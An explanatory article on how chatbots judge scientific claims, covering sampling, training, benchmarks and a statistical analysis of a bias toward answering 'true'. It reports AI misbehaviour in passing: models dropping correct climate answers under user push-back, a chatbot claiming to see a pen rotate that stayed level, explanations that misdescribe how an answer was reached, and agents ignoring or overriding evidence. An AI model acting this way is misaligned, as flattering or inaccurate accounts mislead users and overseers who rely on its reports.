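# Why language models miss false scientific claims, and what their guesses and self-contradictions show

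## How a chatbot comes to call a statement true or false

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Each is built on a large language model, a statistical model of text with billions of adjustable numbers. People use chatbots to check facts, including scientific claims, which are statements about the world that research can support or contradict. Researchers have tested many times whether the answers are reliable, but their results are hard to interpret without knowing roughly how a chatbot arrives at the word "true" or "false".

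A marketing manager might ask ChatGPT whether it is true or false that emotional advertising increases purchase intent (how likely people say they are to buy). *Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025) uses this question as an example of one that managers should ask more than once. When the chatbot replies "True" and adds a paragraph of reasons, it usually hasn't looked up any advertising research, even though the answer reads as if it had.

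### One token at a time

A language model works with tokens, chunks of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary is a fixed list, typically of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers. The model takes in all the text so far, including the manager's question, any earlier conversation and the instructions that the company adds behind the scenes. It computes a score for every token on the list, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Software called the decoder picks one token and adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats for each token in the reply.

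Suppose the model gives "true" a 70% probability of being the first word of the reply and "false" 30%. (These numbers are invented, and a real model would leave a little probability for "Generally", "It" and thousands of other openings.) A decoder can take the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. The manager would then always get "true", with no sign of the 30% probability of "false". Or the decoder can sample, which means picking a token at random according to the probabilities. If the manager asks ten times, each time in a fresh conversation, the average result is seven "true" and three "false". Any two of those answers will disagree 42% of the time, even though the model and the question haven't changed.

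A setting called temperature controls how even the wheel is. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, give the standard formula:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With only two candidates, all that matters is the gap between their scores. A gap of about 0.85 gives 70/30 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature stretches the gap and raising it shrinks the gap, with these results for the manager's question:

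| Temperature | Chance of "true" | Chance of "false" | Chance that ten answers all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98.6% | 1.4% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 15.5% | 19% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 3% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | under 1% |

The last column matters for interpreting experiments that repeat a prompt. The model's scores are identical in all four rows, yet ten matching answers go from rare to normal. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) explains that temperature changes how widely the decoder explores the model's probabilities, but not the information stored in the model. "Temperature zero" is shorthand for greedy decoding, since the formula cannot divide by zero. Hydari and Iqbal warn that even this setting does not guarantee identical output from a commercial service. Some models no longer accept a temperature. Barolo notes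 that GPT-5, for example, has a setting for the amount of reasoning instead.

The 70% is the probability of the next word in a reply, not the model's estimate that the advertising claim is true. It might be high because the research leans that way, because the claim resembles thousands of others that textbooks assert, or because replies to questions in this format tend to begin with "true". The number alone doesn't show which. Only a test against known answers can measure calibration, which is how closely such probabilities match how often the answers are right.

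### Where the 70% comes from

Developers build a chatbot's model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model receives passages from an enormous collection of web pages, books, academic papers and computer code, and predicts the hidden next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers mentioned above) so that the model would have given the actual next token a slightly higher probability. This happens trillions of times.

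A model cannot get good at predicting text without learning a great deal about the world. Predicting what follows "the capital of Texas is" takes some geography. But the model learns to predict what people wrote, and people write false things. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text has no "true" or "false" labels, only examples of fluent language. The model learns to predict an agency's blog post on how emotion sells in the same way as a journal article that found no effect. Removing errors from the text would help only so far, since a model trained on error-free text would still make some errors, according to the research paper behind the post, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

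A pretrained model continues whatever text it is given. Given the manager's question, it might write nine more exam questions about marketing, because that is a plausible continuation. Post-training turns the model into a chatbot. Developers first train it further on examples of instructions paired with good responses. Then people rank several responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers adjust the language model's parameters to make responses that the second model scores highly more likely.

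The people who rank the answers are supposed to prefer accurate ones, so training rewards truth, but only as far as those people can recognise it. Someone comparing two polished paragraphs about purchase intent would need to know the marketing literature to tell which one is right, and most people don't. Barolo adds that this kind of training also rewards agreeableness, which is a drawback in a fact-checker.

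Pretraining and post-training both adjust the same parameters, which give probabilities for tokens. Neither stage produces a table of claims marked true or false. Barolo describes a model as sampling from the token distributions, not retrieving facts from a knowledge base.

A language model can combine separate facts to reach an answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, describes what happened inside one of the company's models when it was asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. The model's internal activity represented first Texas and then Austin. When the researchers swapped "Texas" for "California" partway through, the answer became Sacramento. So something in the parameters functions as knowledge, even if nobody can find an entry for emotional advertising there. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Mesut Cicek,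 lead author of *Unstable Intelligence*, that current tools "just memorize". He made the remark in *AI gets a D*, Washington State University's press account of the study.

The training data also stops at a certain date. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but its training data ended in September 2024. If a large study had overturned the advertising claim between those dates, the model could have learned of it only by looking it up.

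### Reasoning first, or searching the web

The manager's chatbot gave its verdict in the first word. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which can change the verdict because the model computes the probabilities for each next word from all the text so far, including what it has written itself. On the advertising question, the reasoning might include the type of product, or the difference between saying one will buy and actually buying. A 70/30 split could become 90/10 after one chain of reasoning and 35/65 after another.

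Developers teach models to reason largely on mathematics, coding and logic problems, where they can check the final answer and reward the model for getting it right. They can't check a disputed marketing hypothesis this way. Reasoning also doesn't remove chance. Hydari and Iqbal note that a reasoning trace is itself a string of tokens, so a decoder that samples can produce a different trace and a different verdict on the next attempt.

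A model's reasoning sometimes leaves its answer unchanged. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted small reasoning models after each sentence and forced them to answer. One model changed its answer in only 32% of queries, though the share was closer to half on multiple-choice questions. These intermediate answers do not appear in the finished reply, and *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) points out that the final answer does not show when it became the preferred one.

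How much reasoning the manager gets depends partly on a setting. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a slider that lets paying ChatGPT users choose how much reasoning goes into an answer, and a "Think" button for users of the free version. On the Plus and Pro plans, the fastest setting, Instant, does not switch to longer reasoning automatically when a question is complex, according to OpenAI's help pages. Typing "think harder" into the prompt does not change the level either. Two people can therefore ask ChatGPT the same question and get answers produced by quite different procedures.

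Web search adds text to the model's input. The model writes a structured request, in effect "search for emotional advertising purchase intent", and ordinary software runs the search and pastes in the results. The probabilities for "true" and "false" then depend on pages that may be more recent than the training data and that the manager can open and check. This is an improvement over answering from the parameters alone, but it also makes the verdict depend on what the search returns. An advertising agency's success stories would shift the probabilities one way, a careful review of experiments might shift them the other way, and the results can differ from one day to the next. The model still has to weigh what it finds, and it still produces its verdict token by token. OpenAI acknowledges that some questions have no available answer, however long a model searches or reasons.

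### Verdict, explanation and tone

The reply on the manager's screen combines a verdict ("True"), an explanation (the paragraph of reasons) and a tone of certainty. Although it reads as a single judgement, any one of these parts can be good while the others are bad.

If the verdict comes first, the model writes its explanation as a continuation of text that already says "True". If the random draw had produced "False", which had a 30% chance, the same model would have gone on to give reasons for that verdict, perhaps that emotional appeals do little for practical products. Either explanation might read well, but neither would report why the model answered "true" or "false", because the draw decided that.

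*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates the problem with a guessing game in which a user tells a model to secretly choose a number between 1 and 10 and reply only "DONE". Asked later which number it chose, the model answers "7". This does not prove that the model had chosen 7 beforehand, because it computes its answer from the conversation so far, which now includes the later question. Likewise, when a model gives a verdict and then explains it, the explanation may be a rationale made up afterward.

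In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) fixed a wrong verdict in place and let a model fill in the justification around it. The model rationalised the error in 56% of cases. It was a diffusion model, which fills in all parts of a text together instead of writing from left to right, so the figure does not carry over directly to ordinary chatbots. An explanation can also misdescribe how a model reached a correct answer. Anthropic's researchers found that a model added 36 and 59 by making a rough estimate and separately calculating the last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the 1. It had presumably learned to explain sums from people's explanations, but had learned to do them in a different way.

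The tone of an answer comes from the same process. A model can produce "Research consistently shows" because confident prose is common in its training text, or because people ranking answers preferred it. A model that gives "True" a 70% probability and one that gives it 99% could both write "True. Research consistently shows that emotional advertising increases purchase intent," so the reader can't tell them apart. The manager could ask for a percentage, but the reply would also be generated text, and the figure need not match the probabilities the decoder used.

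Studies of chatbots and scientific claims have found three problems with replies like this one. First, chatbots miss many falsehoods, accepting claims that the evidence contradicts or does not support. Cicek and colleagues found this when they tested two versions of ChatGPT on 719 hypotheses from business journals. Both versions are now old. By October 2026, *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (Moon, 2026) was reporting the arrival of a newer generation. Second, chatbots contradict themselves. Cicek recalls hypotheses for which ten identical prompts produced "five true, five false". A chatbot that gave one answer 70% of the time and the other 30% would split evenly like this about one time in ten. Third, their confidence is unreliable, so a wrong verdict can be worded as confidently as a right one.

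## What makes a scientific claim false, and which kinds models catch

To test whether a chatbot catches false claims, researchers need claims they know to be false, and they get these in different ways. Some collect myths that textbooks reject. Cicek and colleagues used hypotheses that business researchers had tested without finding the predicted effect. Others take a genuine finding and reverse it. A chatbot can do well on one of these collections and badly on another, so interpreting its score requires knowing what "false" meant in that test and who decided which claims were false.

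### Six meanings of "false"

A settled falsehood, such as "carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change", is false in the ordinary sense. Many independent kinds of measurement contradict the claim, and the scientists who have reviewed them agree that it is false. This evidence and agreement justify the label, and no single new paper is likely to overturn it.

An unsupported hypothesis is a prediction for which a study found no significant effect. Suppose researchers test whether emotional advertising increases purchase intent, and find no significant difference in intent between people who saw an emotional advertisement and people who saw a plain one. That result alone doesn't show that the hypothesis is false.

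Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. Small studies often fail to get a significant result even when the effect is real. If emotional advertisements raise purchase intent by 0.3 standard deviations, a modest effect, a study with 50 people in each group has only about a 32% chance of a significant result. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 175 people in each group.

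A non-significant result from the small study should therefore barely change anyone's mind. The study will come out non-significant 68% of the time if the effect is 0.3 and 95% of the time if it is zero. A reader who initially thinks these two possibilities are equally likely should lower the probability that the effect is real from 50% to about 42%. A non-significant result from a study with 175 people per group should lower it to about 17%.

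Evidence that any effect is too small to matter would justify calling the claim false. If a study with 5,000 people per group observed a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.05, and a marketing manager could disregard emotional advertising. With 50 people per group and an observed difference of 0.1, the interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.5, so a campaign could still be a big success or backfire.

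A finding is retracted when the journal or the authors withdraw the paper that reported it. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study reporting that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, raised the death rate of hospital patients with Covid-19. Within two weeks, three of its four authors retracted it because they could not verify the data. The retraction removed a reason to believe that the drug was deadly but gave no reason to believe that it was safe. A retracted paper no longer supports its claim, but the claim may still be true.

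Researchers can also create false claims by reversing the direction of a real result. For example, cells exposed to poly(I:C), a synthetic RNA that imitates a virus, make more CXCL10, a protein that attracts immune cells. Changing "more" to "less" makes the statement misreport the finding, as anyone can confirm by comparing it with the original. This method is convenient, but if the published finding was wrong, the reversed claim may be true.

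Sometimes the prompt contains the evidence needed to judge a claim. A user might paste in the report of a trial in which 40 of 200 patients on a drug died, compared with 38 of 200 on a placebo, and ask whether the trial found that the drug reduced deaths. The answer is no, based on the report alone, even if ten larger trials have found that the drug saves lives. A chatbot that says yes because of those larger trials is wrong about this trial, though it may be right about the drug.

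Finally, the evidence on some claims is undecided. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, expressed low confidence in any long-term trend in how often tropical cyclones occur. "Tropical cyclones have become more frequent over the past century" is therefore neither established nor refuted. This judgment rests on an expert assessment of all the evidence. A good answer would be that the evidence is undecided, but a plain true-or-false test doesn't allow that answer. In *LLMs Performance Evaluation*, researchers at Stony Brook University and Brookhaven National Laboratory instead tested four OpenAI models, all since replaced, on climate statements that experts had labelled with levels of confidence.

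### Textbook facts and new evidence

*Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report that UNESCO and University College London released at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026, covers both settled facts and evidence placed in the prompt. The researchers tested up to 33 models on nine climate and environmental datasets, two of which they built (Kitson, 2026, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*). They tested only five of the models in all 13 of the study's languages (Heath, 2026, *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*).

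On textbook-style questions, the best models got between 88% and 96% right, depending on the test. Heath adds that climate scientists judged the models' longer explanations comparable to PhD-level work. Someone who asks a current chatbot a neutral question about a settled point of climate science will usually get the right answer. (The models did much worse after a user disagreed with them.)

The models did worse when they had to judge evidence. Given a scientific claim and a piece of evidence, the best models correctly judged whether the evidence supported or contradicted the claim only 71% to 77% of the time, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). This is roughly what one would expect, because training text repeats textbook facts thousands of times, whereas a model has to read a new piece of evidence and compare it with the claim. But the difference between,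 say, 92% and 74% doesn't measure exactly how much harder the second task is, because percentages from differently built tests are not on a common scale. Random guessing, for example, scores 50% on questions with two options and 25% on questions with four.

The researchers also asked 656 questions about climate policies. Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that the models did relatively well on the effects of single policies. When asked whether two policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects, the models averaged 33.8%, about the 33.3% expected from guessing. The researchers took the correct answers from En-ROADS, a program that simulates energy systems, emissions and warming. A simulation is weaker ground truth than a century of temperature records, but a model that understood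 the subject should still have agreed with a respected simulator more often than it would by guessing.

The language results are easier to interpret, because climate facts are the same in every language. The five models averaged 88.6% in English and did about as well in Spanish, French and Portuguese. They fell to 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. A user asking in Swahili therefore gets a wrong answer 21.7% of the time, nearly twice the 11.4% rate in English. Kitson writes that the report attributes the gap to the amount and quality of training text in each language. Evidently, a model can learn a fact well enough to give it in English and still fail to give it in Swahili.

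### Claims that misuse a real study

Misleading health claims often link to a genuine paper. The paper is sound, but it studied mice, or only 30 volunteers, or something slightly different from what the claim is about. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) uses 84 false claims of this kind from an existing dataset. For each one, experts at the fact-checking site Health Feedback had explained why the cited study did not support it.

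The researchers gave the claims to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model that anyone can download. The models could answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not enough information". They judged each claim from memory, then with passages from the cited study, then with the full study. When they had evidence to read, the instructions were either short or detailed. "Incorrect" was the expected answer every time, and the models gave it this often, averaged over three runs:

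| What the model received | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 85% | 82% | 77% |
| Selected passages, short instructions | 42% | 32% | 35% |
| Selected passages, detailed instructions | 69% | 77% | 48% |
| Full study, short instructions | 33% | 40% | 20% |
| Full study, detailed instructions | 75% | 73% | 45% |

Models surprisingly do best when they have nothing to read, partly because giving them the study changes the question. A model working from memory judges whether the claim is true, while a model given the study judges whether the study supports the claim, and a study of mice doesn't exactly contradict a claim about people. With the full study and short instructions, GPT-5 answered "not enough information" 47% of the time, which is often a defensible answer. That share fell to 10% under detailed instructions, which told the models to answer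 "incorrect" if a claim misrepresents the study.

The scores from memory may also overstate the models' ability. Health Feedback's reviews are on the public web, so GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 may have been trained on them. Since all 84 claims are false, a program that answered "incorrect" to everything would also score 100%. Ghafoor and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest adding well-supported claims to detect a model that is biased toward answering "incorrect".

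Claude Opus 4.7 called 39% of the misleading claims "correct" even with the full study and detailed instructions. It gave the same verdict on all three runs for every claim, though repeated answers tend to agree anyway at a temperature of 0.1.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a model that reaches the expected verdict does so for the same reasons as the human expert. They had GPT-5 split every explanation, human or machine, into separate objections, each with a label from a list of nine fallacies, such as hasty generalisation or causal oversimplification. A model's objection matched the expert's if it had the same label and three models acting as judges rated the two close enough in meaning. When given the full study and detailed instructions, GPT-5 reasoned like the expert on 32% of the claims, Qwen3-32B on 16% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 8%.

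Most of the objections that differed from the expert's were still reasonable. For a claim about hydroxychloroquine, the expert objected that it generalised too hastily. The model made the same objection and added, correctly, that the claim left out relevant evidence. After checking the unmatched objections against the studies, the researchers accepted 82% of all GPT-5's objections, 80% of Qwen3-32B's and 87% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Claude Opus 4.7 missed the most false claims, but when it did reject one, its reasons held up most often. These acceptance rates are less reliable than the verdicts, because the three judges were the same three models under test, and a single author, who knew which model had written each objection, checked the objections against the studies.

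To test whether memorised reviews explained the results, the researchers tried ten false claims from 2025 and 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each rejected 70% of them, and Qwen3-32B rejected 80%. GPT-5 matched the human reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 12% for Qwen3-32B. GPT-5's training data ended in 2024, so it can't have memorised reviews of these claims. Ten claims are too few to conclude much else, since rejecting seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

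### Laboratories that disagree

Judging whether a claim fits one study is hard, and it is harder when several studies conflict or seem to, as they often do. If one paper reports that a drug raises a protein's level and another reports that the drug lowers it, both may be right if the doses or tissues differed. In *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026) built a puzzle that separates working out which findings to compare from reasoning about the comparisons.

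In the puzzle, several laboratories have repeated some of one another's experiments. A copying accident may have flipped all the signs in some laboratories' records, so that increases appear as decreases. The model has to work out whose records the accident flipped. If laboratories A and B ran the same experiment and report the same direction, the accident flipped both records or neither. If they report opposite directions, it flipped exactly one. Write x = 0 for an intact record and x = 1 for a flipped one, and let ⊕ give 0 when two values match and 1 when they differ. Three comparisons might then give:

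x(A) ⊕ x(B) = 0

x(B) ⊕ x(C) = 0

x(A) ⊕ x(C) = 1

No solution satisfies all of these constraints. If A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C, but the last line requires A and C to differ. The best anyone can do is satisfy as many as possible.

Each real puzzle had 12 laboratories and 24 constraints. Of these, 22 were comparisons, and the other two were the statuses of two laboratories, which the model was given at the start. The researchers checked all 4,096 combinations of statuses and kept only puzzles in which one combination satisfied 23 constraints, one runner-up satisfied 22, and no other satisfied more than 21.

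Then they wrote the same constraints as scientific prose. They turned each comparison into two laboratory reports with different wording, for instance that CXCL10 fell after exposure to poly(I:C) and that poly(I:C) reduced CXCL10. They did not indicate which reports belonged together. In one version, the researchers arranged the reported directions so that the runner-up agreed with expected biology on 15 to 21 more of the 44 reports than the best-supported answer did. In a neutral version, they removed this advantage by reversing both reports in some of the pairs. Laboratories that agreed before the reversal still agreed after it, so the logic did not change.

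Each model attempted 48 puzzles in every version. A solution counted only if all 12 laboratories were right:

| How the model received the puzzle | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints stated directly | 90% | 96% |
| Reports, neutral biology | 77% | 79% |
| Reports, biology favours the runner-up | 65% | 27% |
| The same, plus a request to formalise the problem | 88% | 44% |
| The same, plus a sentence saying that the experiments are paired | 85% | 92% |

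Claude Opus 5 can clearly do the logic, but it chose the runner-up in 34 of 48 puzzles when biology favoured that answer, compared with once when the biology was neutral. Claude Sonnet 5 was even more susceptible. It solved 44 puzzles when the constraints were stated directly, but none when it had to read reports in which biology favoured the runner-up.

GPT-5.6 Sol seems less swayed by expected biology. The difference between its 65% and 77% is not statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from −4 to 29 percentage points, so expected biology may have no effect on it or a large one. GPT-5.6 Terra, a related model that was weaker at the bare logic, chose the runner-up in 34 of 48 puzzles when biology favoured that answer.

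The runner-up was wrong by the terms of the puzzle, since the prompt allowed for one faulty comparison and the runner-up needed two. A biologist might still prefer it, because a second copying error is easier to believe than a series of experiments that came out backwards. Zeevi and colleagues do not treat sticking to the constraints as the more scientific choice. They also note that a model proposed the "expected" directions and no one validated them against real biology.

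The more worrying result is that Claude Opus 5's score depended heavily on one sentence. Telling the model that two laboratories had independently performed each experiment raised its score from 44% to 92%, even though the sentence didn't say which reports formed the pairs. Real papers don't usually include such a sentence. Without it, the model may have failed to compare the right reports and relied on what sounded biologically normal, but the researchers can't confirm this because they saw only its final answers.

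### Whether models update on evidence at all

A broader explanation for failures like these is that language models don't respond to evidence. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, a YouTuber called FatherPhi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok what happens when someone holds a pen level with both hands and lets go of one end. They predicted that the free end would swing down. He let go on live video, and the pen stayed level in his other hand. ChatGPT said it had seen the pen rotate "exactly as expected". The chatbots could see the pen well enough to name its colour and brand.

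Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, thinks the video shows that systems built on language models cannot think events through as people do. He argues that training a chatbot to get the pen right would not fix this underlying problem. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which he wrote with Capraro and Perc, argues that a model samples true and false sentences from the same distribution, token by token, and that nothing in this procedure distinguishes them. Unlike people, a model has no beliefs that experience can correct, so more data and more parameters make it more fluent without changing what it does. On this view, search tools also make a model more convincing without making it more knowledgeable.

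This is accurate as a description of token sampling, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the probabilities depend on everything in the prompt, including the evidence. The laboratory puzzles gave the status of two laboratories, which left 1,024 possible answers. Claude Opus 5 found the right one in 46 of 48 puzzles. That result requires using the evidence, whether or not one calls the process belief. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) criticises the comparison with people on different grounds. It argues that Quattrociocchi and his co-authors count the human's body, society and institutions but only the machine's text generator, which guarantees a deep difference before anyone looks at an experiment.

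A more modest version of the argument, that models can use evidence but often fail to, has considerable support. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied AI agents, which are language models connected to tools, on tasks such as identifying the substances in an unknown solution. In 68% of the runs they analysed, the agent obtained a result and then ignored it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tried to test. The agent revised a belief because evidence had refuted it in only 26% of runs.

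The 26% is a share of all runs, including any in which the agent's first idea was right and needed no revision. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS, all older than the ones that solved the laboratory puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the steps in the runs.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes a cleaner test. The researchers gave agents scientific data to analyse, then reran each task with the crucial evidence removed or reversed. When the evidence was reversed, 61% of runs followed it to the new answer, so the models can update, but 30% kept the old answer even though the data contradicted it. A scientist might have good reason to distrust data that contradict known biology, but would presumably say so, and most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. When the evidence was removed, agents often reported that the data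 did not support an answer, then gave the expected answer anyway.

The UNESCO and University College London results pose another problem for the sweeping argument. The models in that study dropped correct answers when a user merely disagreed. That is a bad reason to change an answer, but systems that can't take in anything new would be unlikely to change theirs so readily.

Better procedures may help. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own work spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on explicitly revising a belief. The researchers then made an agent follow a protocol that required it to give each hypothesis a probability and tie every later change to specific evidence. This agent did revise its beliefs, and its final verdicts depended more on the evidence it had collected than on its initial guesses. This seems to conflict with the view of Ríos-García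 and colleagues that the software around a model can't repair its reasoning. However, the agent assigned its own probabilities, and a language model could learn to write a tidy record of revising its beliefs without having revised them.

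## Recognising false claims versus tending to answer "true"

Cicek and colleagues took their 719 hypotheses from 127 open-access articles published since 2021 in nine marketing and management journals. They tested the free version of ChatGPT on these hypotheses in mid-2024, when it ran GPT-3.5, and again in mid-2025, when it ran GPT-5 mini. In each round, they asked whether each hypothesis was true or false, repeated the identical prompt ten times, and marked an answer correct if it matched the original study's finding.

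GPT-3.5 was right 76.5% of the time and GPT-5 mini 80%. But on hypotheses that the original studies had not supported, GPT-3.5 was right only 13.6% of the time and GPT-5 mini 16.4%. The newer model called about five out of six of these hypotheses true.

The researchers acknowledge they can't verify that every supported hypothesis is true and every unsupported one false, although they say classroom exercises with known answers produced similar error rates. They formally tested only ChatGPT. They report similar results from brief trials with other chatbots, and Cicek told Washington State University the same, but neither account includes figures. The article describes the prompt without quoting it. The exact wording matters because "Is this true?" and "Did research support this?" are different questions, and the university's account of the study doesn't distinguish between them.

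### Discrimination, response bias and base rate

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse judgements, explains how one chatbot can score 80% overall and 16.4% on unsupported hypotheses. Suppose that a chatbot in effect gives every claim a plausibility score and answers "true" whenever the score is above some threshold. Discrimination is how well its answers separate true claims from false ones. Response bias is a tendency to give one answer whatever the claim, and it depends on the threshold. A low threshold produces many "true" answers, including to false claims. The base rate is the share of claims in the test that are true, so it doesn't depend on the chatbot.

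A common measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of true claims that the chatbot calls true, F is the share of false claims that it calls true, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A chatbot that answers "true" equally often to both kinds of claim has a d′ of zero. These two imaginary chatbots both have a d′ of 1 and differ only in their thresholds:

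| | Low threshold | Middle threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True claims it calls true | 98% | 69% |
| False claims it calls false | 16% | 69% |
| Score if 80% of the claims are true | 81% | 69% |
| Score if 50% of the claims are true | 57% | 69% |

Moving the threshold raises the share of false claims caught from 16% to 69%, although the chatbot hasn't learned anything. Which chatbot looks better depends on how many of the test's claims are true. If most of them are, a chatbot that answers "true" to nearly everything scores well.

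*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a real case of this kind, on a different question. Four commercial models classified short German chat messages as written by a person or an AI, and rated their confidence. No model labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI with any of the prompts tested. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked a random AI message as more likely to be AI than a random human one between 69% and 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. It could distinguish the two reasonably well while still nearly always answering "human", so a catch rate of 16% doesn't by itself show that a model can't discriminate.

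The d′ formula assumes that plausibility varies as much among true claims as among false ones. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three models on factual questions in 168,000 trials, and the assumption failed for all three. Values of d′ for language models are therefore rough.

### What an accuracy of 80% is worth

Cicek and colleagues do not report what share of the 719 hypotheses the original studies supported, but their percentages imply a minimum. Call this share s, and call GPT-5 mini's accuracy on the supported hypotheses a. Then

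0.80 = s × a + (1 − s) × 0.164

Since a is at most 1, s must be at least 0.636/0.836, or 76.1%. A program that answered "true" every time would score at least 76.1%. GPT-5 mini scored at most 4 percentage points higher. If the original studies supported more than 80% of the hypotheses, the program would have scored higher than GPT-5 mini.

The article adjusts for guessing and arrives at an "effective" accuracy of 60%, which it attributes to Cohen's kappa. Kappa is the improvement over chance as a fraction of the greatest possible improvement:

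κ = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

If chance accuracy is 50%, as it is for a coin flip, an accuracy of 80% gives (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60. (According to the university's press release, accuracy was 60% better than chance in both years, but the same formula gives 53% for GPT-3.5.) Cohen's kappa instead compares the chatbot with a guesser who says "true" as often as the chatbot did, and that guesser does much better than a coin flip when most of the hypotheses are supported.

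The calculations below start from the published percentages for GPT-5 mini. The article itself contains none of these results. Each column assumes a different share of supported hypotheses:

| Step | s = 76.1% | s = 80% | s = 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for always answering "true" | 76.1% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-5 mini's accuracy on supported hypotheses | 100% | 95.9% | 91.2% |
| Share of its answers that were "true" | 96.1% | 93.4% | 90.1% |
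| Chance accuracy at that share | 74.0% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Hypotheses called "true" that were supported | 79% | 82% | 86% |
| Hypotheses called "false" that were unsupported | 100% | 50% | 25% |

Kappa is therefore at most about 0.23, well below 0.60. The sixth row matters more to someone using the chatbot. If the original studies supported 80% of the hypotheses, a "true" from GPT-5 mini raised the probability of support only from 80% to 82%. The rarer answer, "false", was more informative, raising the probability that a hypothesis was unsupported from 20% to 50%.

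These figures show for certain that GPT-5 mini leans strongly towards "true". Its discrimination is probably weak too, but that is harder to establish because kappa also tends to be low when nearly all the answers are the same. The implied d′ is about 0.8 if s is 80% and about 0.4 if s is 85%. At the minimum s of 76.1%, d′ has no finite value, since GPT-5 mini would never have rejected a supported hypothesis. Cicek and colleagues could settle the matter by publishing the number of supported hypotheses.

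Most of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini came from calling more of the supported hypotheses true. Overall accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points. Unsupported hypotheses make up at most 24% of the test, and accuracy on them rose by 2.8 points, so they contributed at most 0.7 points of the gain. GPT-5 mini must therefore have answered "true" at least 2 percentage points more often than GPT-3.5 did.

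The researchers also found that a hypothesis tended to get a similar score in both years, with a correlation of 0.77, and take this as a sign that the model's reasoning had barely changed. But two programs that always answered "true" would have a correlation of 1, however differently they worked inside, because both would be right about every supported hypothesis and wrong about every unsupported one.

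### Why ChatGPT said "true" so often

The simplest explanation for models' tendency to answer "true" is that it is the best guess. Journals mostly publish hypotheses that worked out, and an academic hypothesis is easy to recognise from its phrasing. If a model can't tell whether a particular prediction succeeded, it will score best by assuming success.

The numbers fit this explanation well. If s is 80%, a judge who knew this and discriminated exactly as well as GPT-5 mini did would get the highest possible score by rejecting fewer than 8% of the unsupported hypotheses. GPT-5 mini rejected 16.4%, so on this assumption it said "true" slightly less often than it should have to maximise its score. Its lean towards "true" therefore need not be a defect in its reasoning.

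It would still be a problem for a marketing manager with ideas of her own, because no journal has selected them. Suppose that only 30% of her ideas would succeed, and that the chatbot accepts and rejects them at the same rates as in the s = 80% column. It would call about 87% of them true, and those would have a 33% chance of succeeding, so she would learn almost nothing from hearing "true".

A model trained on published research might also overestimate how often scientific predictions come true. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses reported as successful minus the share that are true or hold up when other researchers repeat the work. In its example, 92% are reported as successful and only 36% hold up, a gap of 56 percentage points. A model that learned the 92% rate would predict what papers report well but would often be wrong about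 what is true. Cicek and colleagues scored answers against what papers reported, so their test would reward such a model.

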